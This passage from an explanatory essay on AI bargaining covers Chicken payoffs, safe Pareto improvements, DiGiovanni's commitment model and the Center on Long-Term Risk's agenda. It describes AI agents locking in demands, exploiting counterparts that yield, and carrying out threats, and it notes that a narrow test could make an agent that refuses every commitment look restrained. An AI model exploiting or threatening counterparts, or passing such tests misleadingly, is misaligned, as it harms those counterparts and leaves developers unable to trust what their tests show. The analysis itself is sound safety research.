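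Suppose that in Chicken a driver gets 1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone, 0 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. Each driver's worst efficient outcome is then to swerve alone, for −1. The guarantee replaces a certain crash with an outcome worth −1 to each driver, such as a lottery with a 10% chance of a crash and a 90% chance that both swerve. Neither driver gains by choosing a clash over swerving, but if both have committed to going straight, each loses 1 instead of 10.

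The guarantee adds nothing in the division game. The agent's worst efficient deal gives the counterpart all 100 units and leaves the agent with 0, which is also what the agent gets if bargaining fails. Like surrogate goals, the guarantee helps when a failed negotiation leads to a war or a carried-out threat, rather than just a lost sale.

The proof that agents would individually choose these arrangements also requires three strong conditions. Each agent must be able to verify the other's program, they must commit independently, and neither may expect the other to bargain harder because a fallback exists. Clippy's worry about Friendly, described earlier, would violate the last condition. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda lists all three for further work. It also reports that one of the 2024 algorithms is flawed because it offers a fallback even to counterparts that have become more aggressive,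 and suggests that making the offer conditional would probably fix this.

A counterpart that has already locked in a demand without a renegotiation clause can't take part, so the method has to be in place before the ultimatum. Deciding when to commit is therefore more complicated than choosing between early and late.

### Commitments worth making early

The model in DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) allows for this. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each eventually commit to a program, a procedure that determines what they will demand and what they will do if bargaining fails. The bargaining phase starts once each knows the other's program. Before then, each can at any time commit to some limit on the program it will use, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities.

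A program can make its demand depend on the other side's program. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Her program would exploit an agent that always gives in, such as one trained to yield to any locked-in demand, but would split evenly with an agent that doesn't, as long as that agent also accepts half.

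Alice can also commit in part. Without yet fixing a demand, she might hand later decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal, or adopt a norm of impartial bargaining that others can inspect. If she is not ready to commit to a sophisticated program, she might close her information channel so that Bob cannot influence her by locking in a high demand first. She would then avoid rewarding early commitment without having to make a demand herself. The risk is that Bob might do the same, and each could then commit without knowing what the other had done.

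The model allows for clashes between agents with mistaken beliefs about each other, because it doesn't assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, which leaves out the bluffing central to reputational bargaining. It also leaves out developers' decisions about which dispositions to train. It can therefore help a developer work out which commitments an agent should hold back from, but it doesn't predict how an agent trained to hold back will behave.

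The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda comes closer to addressing that question. The Center warns that interventions against hasty, irreversible commitments might "excessively delay commitments that would actually support" safe Pareto improvements, so it plans to test for narrow failures instead of broad patterns of bargaining.

In the Chicken example, an agent that postpones every commitment until it has finished deliberating would also postpone the promise to accept a lottery instead of a crash. If it then went straight against a counterpart committed to doing the same, both would lose 10 instead of 1. A developer could try to prevent this by training the agent to avoid unconditional demands while leaving it free to make promises that only limit the damage from a clash. To check that the training had worked, the developer would need to offer the agent both kinds of commitment, because an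 agent that refused every commitment would look just as restrained in a test that offered only demands.
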